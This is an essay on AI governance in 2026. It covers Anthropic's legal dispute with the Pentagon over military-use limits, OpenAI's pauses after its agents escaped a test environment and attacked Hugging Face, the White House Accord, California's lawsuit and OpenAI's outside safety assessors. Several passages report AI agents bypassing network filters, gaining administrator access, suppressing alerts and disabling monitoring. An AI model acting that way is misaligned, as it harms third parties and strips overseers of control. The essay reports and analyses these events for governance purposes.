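A charter also can't show how much pressure a board member would withstand before giving in. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if that hurt its share price. The warning doesn't oblige the directors to do so, and a company whose directors always put profit first could have issued the same one.

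## The court record of the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the US government told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI models and threatened severe penalties if it refused. Anthropic refused and later sued. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial product. These terms allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks a target without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the Northern District of California's *Order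 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

At first the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, while discussing a new platform for Claude, it told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not foreseen what AI could do. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

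On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At that stage the government was setting a general condition for its suppliers, as any large buyer might.

The Pentagon may not have wanted to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides mainly disagreed about who should set the limits. Anthropic wanted them in the contract, and the Pentagon didn't want a supplier to have a veto.

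Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

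Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. He allowed agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

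Several agencies cut off access to Claude that day. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters formally designating it a supply-chain risk. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued five days later.

Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the Act can force a company to supply a model on terms it rejects. If he had used the Act, a safety board could have kept its own view of the risk while the company obeyed, as it could with any lawful order.

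### Why the case went to two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes: 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which protects the Pentagon's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law that covers federal agencies more widely. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, as the court explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic therefore had to challenge the § 4713 designation there, while it challenged the § 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's announcements before Lin in California.

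| Question | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Can the supplier respond before the decision? | The statute doesn't require it | Yes, unless the matter is urgent |
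| Must officials find that milder measures aren't reasonably available? | Yes | Yes |
| Which court decided? | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result by late November 2026 | Struck down | Upheld, but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### Judge Lin's rulings

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated 26 March, suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, but Judge Lin thought the government had probably broken the law by going further. She reasoned that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they could simply have changed suppliers. She noted that the Pentagon had never before applied the designation to a US company.

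On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. The government's whole written case for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael had signed on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Pentagon rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while he was still negotiating the contract.

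Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company submitted evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model first. The government offered no contrary evidence. It dropped the argument and said instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

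Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. Hegseth had talked about forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael was close to signing a new contract the day after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its newer model.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In the memo, Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Once Anthropic showed that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same if the company had kept quiet. The government's lawyers said it would have, because Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was enough to destroy trust. Lin replied that similar limits had been in place for years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and that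 no official had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

This legal test resembles the test of actual independence used for boards, except that it concerns what the government would have done. That isn't obvious here. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract term, which supports the government. But Amodei had published an essay about military and surveillance uses of AI in January and given a newspaper interview in February, so Hegseth could already have been angry about the publicity.

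Some of the measures were unlawful regardless of motive. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic. His letters to Congress left out the required discussion of milder measures. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

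### When pressure on speech becomes illegal

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission's informal pressure on book distributors was unconstitutional censorship. The commission had written to distributors, naming publications it considered unsuitable for young people and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers later visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book, but a distributor withdrew the titles.

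In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pushed insurers to drop it because of its views, in part by offering one insurer leniency over unrelated violations. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, which the NRA still had to prove, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten to use state power against those who keep dealing with it.

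Hegseth's order to military contractors looks similar, because it would have punished Anthropic by cutting it off from its customers. Lin cited *Vullo* for the narrower point that officials can violate free speech by targeting business relationships. She was answering the government's argument that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech.

These rulings still leave the government a lot of room to act, including by no longer buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that by June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other suppliers. Lin did not order it to reverse that move. However, officials may not end a contract solely to silence criticism. When Lin asked the government's lawyer about such a case, he would not concede this limit.

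Congress may also legislate, for example by banning certain autonomous weapons or setting the terms on which the military buys AI. Such a law would still have to be constitutional, but members would have to vote on it in public, and companies could challenge its wording. The rule against coercion also applies to officials who want more caution. They may not punish a developer for arguing publicly that its model is safe.

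This law protects a safety board's statements better than its decisions. If a committee quietly blocks a model and officials punish the company, a court may find no speech to protect. If the committee published its reasons, the company would have a stronger claim, but the officials might also be angrier. Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's Trust has a known right to publish its conclusions, so this protection may not help them much.

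### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, which they described as mainly financial, but gave more weight to the danger of managing the military's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". They also thought Anthropic had not shown that the designation was stopping it from speaking, and agreed to hear the case quickly.

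On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, relied on the word "manipulate". He held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, could count as manipulating the product even if the company meant well. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, the statute covers what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. The § 3252 definition is narrower because it requires an adversary.

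The majority also thought the Pentagon had reason to worry. Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad.

Lin had found similar incidents much less alarming. The health agency whose requests Claude refused had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the military case, an unnamed executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could supply updates.

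The different statutes can explain why one designation survived and the other didn't, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both were judging the same officials' reaction to the same company. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. If he is right, a company can't avoid punishment by refusing quietly, whereas on Lin's view Anthropic might have lost only the contract if it had refused more quietly.

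Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not a US company that openly builds safety limits into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority's reading creates a problem for safety boards. A committee might approve a model only on condition that the developer trains it to refuse some dangerous requests. If the Pentagon uses the model and wants those requests answered, that condition could become the basis for a designation. The ruling doesn't require developers to remove their safeguards, but it makes keeping them riskier for those that sell to the military. A developer could reduce the conflict by supplying a separate government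 version, as Anthropic did, but a board might think some safeguards are necessary for every customer.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

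Unless that happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling still stops agencies from enforcing Trump's wider ban and the Pentagon from telling contractors to avoid Anthropic altogether.

### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was worth little to Anthropic, roughly 1% of its annual revenue according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). Amodei had already offered to give the contract up, so the threat to cancel it put no pressure on him.

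The other threats were far more serious. In sworn statements to Lin's court, Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

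Anthropic needed to show harm to win an injunction, so it had a reason to make its losses look large. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures before most of that growth. The dispute also brought in new users. In the first week of March, Claude became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Android stores, though such attention may not last.

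In the earlier model of breaking points, whether a person gives in depends on the loss they expect. Anthropic knowingly risked billions of dollars, but it may have thought a judge would step in before it lost much. Judge Lin stepped in 27 days after Trump's announcement. The refusal therefore shows that the company would accept a large risk, but not whether it would have held out if it had expected to lose in court.

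Investors disagreed about the refusal. Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors, one of whom had recently sold. J.D. Russell respected the company's position but regretted the public argument, and thought Anthropic should be realistic about what America's adversaries were doing. Jacques Tohme disagreed with the company's stance. Patrick Hable expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and thought the company had done the right thing either way.

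Six people tell us little about a company with more than 270 investors, and the largest investors have the most influence. Mathews relays reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side. Jassy also met Amodei. Two investment firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution. These contacts suggest that government pressure can reach a company through its investors, as expected, but not that the pressure changed anyone's decision.

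Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until November, so no visible fall in the price added to the pressure on its directors.

### Who decided to refuse?

In Lin's August ruling, Amodei and his staff act for Anthropic. Amodei negotiated with Michael, met Hegseth and announced the refusal. Heck described the meeting in a sworn statement, and other executives explained how the technology works. Lin never mentions the company's board or the Trust.

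That omission proves very little, because Lin could decide whether the government had broken the law without knowing how Anthropic had reached its decision. The directors may have voted on the refusal in advance or only heard about it from Amodei. A dispute that could cost billions would normally go to a company's board, so it would be surprising if the directors had no part in it. They also kept Amodei in his job afterwards, which suggests they at least tolerated the refusal.

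The trustees' role is harder to guess, because a dispute over contract terms doesn't require them to use their power over board seats.

The refusal is therefore good evidence about Amodei and his senior staff, but much weaker evidence about either body. The two limits were already in the Pentagon's terms in March 2025, months before officials objected to them, so Amodei didn't invent them to defy the government. He gave up most of the other restrictions, and the company later worked with officials on Mythos. Someone who opposed whatever the government wanted would probably have done neither.

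A safety board matters most when the chief executive wants to give in and the board doesn't. In this dispute the chief executive refused, so nobody outside the company can tell what the board would have done without him. Minutes showing that the directors discussed the ultimatum between 24 and 26 February would help. Evidence of whether any director or trustee argued for accepting it would help more.

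### The policy revision of the same week

Anthropic also weakened one of its safety commitments that week. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more dangerous. A new version took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

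The company's reason was that if one developer stops while the others continue, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. Critics could reply that the pledge lapses when competitors are close, which is when it is most needed.

The previous version of the policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the directors and trustees had a more definite role in this decision than in the refusal.

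The timing of Anthropic's policy revision doesn't by itself show that it was a concession to the Pentagon. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The revised policy was about when the company should pause its own development, so it gave Hegseth nothing he had demanded. Amodei publicly refused to drop the two limits two days after the revision took effect. A company is also unlikely to rewrite a long technical policy in response to a meeting held on the day the policy takes effect.

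Pressure could still have played a part. The dispute had begun the previous autumn, probably while staff were working on the new version, and the directors may have wanted to look less restrictive to the administration in general. That would be anticipatory compliance, and there would be no demand for a court to examine. Dated drafts would help settle the question. If the company was already planning to drop the pledge before the dispute began in autumn 2025, competition would be the better explanation.

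Whatever the cause, the change removed a rule that directors could have cited to officials who wanted development to continue. The directors can still pause development, but they would now have to defend the decision as their own judgement.

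## Observed conduct: boards, pauses and government demands in 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. One of the two models involved was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In the following months, OpenAI stopped some training and held back a new model. The public record doesn't show whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) insisted on these steps or only heard about them.

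### Pauses and withheld models

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

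In September, OpenAI began a broader pause, halting other training and testing of its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

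OpenAI announced the pauses as company decisions. It doesn't appear to have disclosed whether the SSC ordered them, approved them or learned of them afterwards. The committee's written power covers releases, so its right to act was clearest for GPT-6.1 Astra. But if executives had already decided to hold the model back, the committee never needed to use that right.

Officials were pressing OpenAI in both directions. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, while President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Either releasing the model or holding it back would have suited one of them. Holding it back after Trump had spoken against guardrails is weak evidence of independence from the White House. Trump doesn't appear to have asked for this model, and OpenAI had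 good legal and commercial reasons to be careful because its agents had just broken into another firm.

Other developers slowed down at about the same time. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta doesn't appear to have an equivalent of OpenAI's SSC. Managers can evidently delay a model without such a committee, so a delay at OpenAI doesn't show that the SSC acted.

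Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos is also hard to interpret. In April, White House officials were discussing working with the company on Mythos. If the government expected to have access, it lost little from the restriction, so the release wouldn't show whether anyone at Anthropic could refuse officials.

These decisions would be more informative if they had involved open disagreement. If the SSC had delayed a model that OpenAI's executives wanted to sell, or the Trust had replaced a director over a release, outsiders would at least know that the body had used its power.

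### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, the companies agreed to four layers of protection:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop models from gaining access they shouldn't have.
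- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor who assesses the controls and the monitoring.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the internal team and the auditor and receives reports from both.

The board committee matters most here because the Accord could give its members information that management doesn't control. If an auditor reports to the directors, they can compare the auditor's account with the executives'.

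How much an audit helps depends on who hires the auditor and what the auditor may examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai's criticism seems right, since the Accord is a single page with little room for definitions, although she runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict professional standards.

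The Accord is also vague about whom the board committee should be independent of. Stock exchange rules on directors' independence from management have exceptions. Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

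Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no executives on it, so it would probably count as independent of management. One of its two members, Chris Liddell, worked in Trump's first White House. The four layers would allow this because they don't require independence from the government, which Trump had little reason to ask for.

The reports may also go no further than the committee. As Crowell & Moring describes the layers, none requires directors to publish or act on the auditor's findings. After a call from an official, the directors could therefore approve a model that the auditor had warned was dangerous, without the company breaking its promise.

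### Who watches the signatories

At the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, consult companies and public groups, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. None of these tasks amounts to checking whether the companies have kept their commitments.

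Crowell & Moring names four leaders of the Force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo behind its designation as a supply-chain risk.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

Together, the first three have influence over secret intelligence, investigations and military contracts, which are among the main ways a government can pressure a private board. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss Ferguson without giving a reason.

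A vague promise could give these officials more influence than a precise one. If the Accord specified what an audit must cover, a company could show that it had complied. As it stands, Michael could ask a developer whether it was honouring the spirit of the Accord, and the developer would have to guess what would satisfy him. There is no evidence that anyone on the Force has done this. The vagueness also helps companies, because an official would struggle to prove a breach.

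The signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set standards also creates a risk under competition law. Crowell & Moring notes that private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, also enforces competition law, so a board that wanted to delay a model as part of a common standard might depend on the FTC to treat the standard as a safety measure and not as collusion.

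Legislation could settle some of this in public. The Accord's signatories said only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". But California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent evaluation and stronger corporate governance.

OpenAI has so far given the clearest account of acting on the Accord. It wrote that a new programme of outside assessments would support its commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI already had a board safety committee. Google, Meta and xAI described no such committee in their 2025 frameworks, so creating one would be a bigger change for them.

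### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and claims that in the weeks before it, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

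Bonta describes other incidents, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these cases are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also noted OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

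The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim.

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. It might count many more violations, for example by counting misleading statements separately. Even so, the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

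Company spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI engaged constructively, accusing it of answering his subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates a subpoena to September, and IBTimes UK dates one to October. Both may be right, since the complaint refers to more than one subpoena.

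Pusateri objected that OpenAI was being singled out. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which is a good reason to start with OpenAI. But Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. If Bonta never investigated comparable incidents at other developers, his choice of target would look more political.

California also has money at stake, which makes the lawsuit harder to dismiss as a risk-free gesture. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. However, Bonta doesn't have to balance the budget, and an attorney general may gain votes by suing an unpopular company.

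### Does the lawsuit support the committee's judgement or replace it?

In the opening pages of the complaint, Bonta blames OpenAI's "internal culture" and doesn't mention the SSC. His suit against the Foundation still matters to the committee, because its members are Foundation directors and a court order would bind the organisation they help to run.

The lawsuit pressures OpenAI to be more careful, but it does so openly, unlike a private letter hinting that an official is unhappy. The company can see the allegations, contest them and appeal. Both claims rest on general state law, so Bonta did not need the 2025 memorandum on the SSC to sue.

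A court could support the SSC by filling a gap in its powers. The SSC can delay a release, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. A judge might order OpenAI to isolate its test systems better or to have people watch its agents, and the SSC would still decide which models were safe enough to release. If the judge instead barred OpenAI from releasing certain models without the state's approval, the state would be making the SSC's main decision. The SSC could still record its own view, but that view would matter much less.

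The lawsuit may influence the members before a judge orders anything. If the SSC delays a model next spring, it may be worried about the model, the lawsuit or both. A delay wouldn't prove that the members had given in to the legal threat, because the complaint also contains evidence that gives them good reason to be more careful, such as evidence that agents can switch off their own monitoring.

The lawsuit might also reveal what the committee did in July. If the case proceeds, Bonta can ask for minutes and messages from the weeks before the attack. These records could show that members asked about the test environment and received false reassurance, or that none of them asked. But members who expect such requests may write less down, which would make their later decisions harder to study.

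### The outside assessors

On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of the four had published its terms three days earlier, so the announcement wasn't a hurried reply to the lawsuit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. But Bonta was already investigating by November, and OpenAI had signed the Accord, so OpenAI was under considerable pressure to announce something.

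Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such assessors need to work inside a company. Outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Such tests would not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also can't reveal the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

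| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
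| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the models | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. From early December, Transluce staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

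Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of confidential material. The SSC will receive the full findings unredacted. Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or raise its concerns with the SSC directly.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

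### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation.

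OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whatever the merits of those dismissals, other employees may hesitate to report something awkward to an assessor if their employer has to know about the contact. One of the dismissed researchers, Mikita Balesni, has said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more.

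In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers the four organisations good choices and is glad the work is happening, but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly independent inquiry would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors published support much of the article's criticism.

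OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A developer also has legitimate reasons to restrict outsiders' access to its most valuable secrets, especially when its models can help with cyberattacks. These reasons justify vetting assessors and keeping some technical details out of their reports, but they do much less to justify requiring assessors to involve OpenAI before hearing an employee's concerns.

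The new terms still improve on the inquiry that followed the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Four months gives people time to check such work and to ask further questions once they have understood the first answers.

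Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported another of OpenAI's conditions, that it should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be harmful if a company used the time to release a model before the public learned what was wrong with it.

### How witnesses could help a board under pressure

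Suppose an official wants a model released and the SSC has doubts. Without outside assessors, the committee relies on OpenAI's staff, and executives who fear losing contracts might soften the staff's report before the committee sees it. This is much harder to do if an outside assessor sends unredacted findings directly to the committee. Members also can't later claim that nobody told them, which gives them a reason to refuse the release if they expect a future court or administration to ask what they knew.

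Assessors could also help outsiders tell whether a committee is responding to evidence or to pressure, which is hard to determine for Arthur Burns's rate cut in 1971. If an assessor records how dangerous a model looks before officials get involved, and the committee then changes its decision without new evidence, pressure becomes a more likely explanation.

Transluce's terms weaken this protection where a board most needs it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include a model awaiting release. The committee could read a damning report and approve the model anyway, and Transluce could tell the public little more than that restrictions had affected its conclusions. A short public statement that the committee had received a serious warning would expose few secrets if it left out technical details.

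The process for settling disputes has a similar weakness. Assessors rely on the SSC to obtain information that executives withhold, and the SSC relies on assessors for a second opinion. If officials have won over a majority of the committee, an assessor can't appeal to anyone higher inside OpenAI. Apollo's right to describe its limits publicly is valuable because it doesn't depend on the committee's willingness to resist pressure.

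Officials could also pressure the assessors. METR, Transluce and similar groups are far smaller than OpenAI, so an investigation or a visa problem could quickly disrupt their work. Having four assessors provides less protection than it might seem to, because each examines a different question. If an official frightened Transluce away, nobody else would be examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Two assessors covering the same subject would be harder to silence and could catch each other's mistakes.

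Embarrassing findings from outsiders can still reach the public. According to NPR, METR's recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research raised fears about where the technology is heading and led to calls for regulation. A committee that wanted to refuse an official could cite such a report instead of asking the public to trust its private judgement.

None of the four OpenAI assessments covers what government officials say to directors. Even an assessor who knows a model thoroughly may not know that the White House called a director about it. Drechsel could study pressure on the Federal Reserve because presidents' schedules recorded their contacts with Fed officials. A developer could keep a similar log of every conversation its directors or trustees have with government officials about a model, and let an outside assessor compare the dates with the board's decisions.

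## Arguments over whether a private board should be able to refuse an elected government

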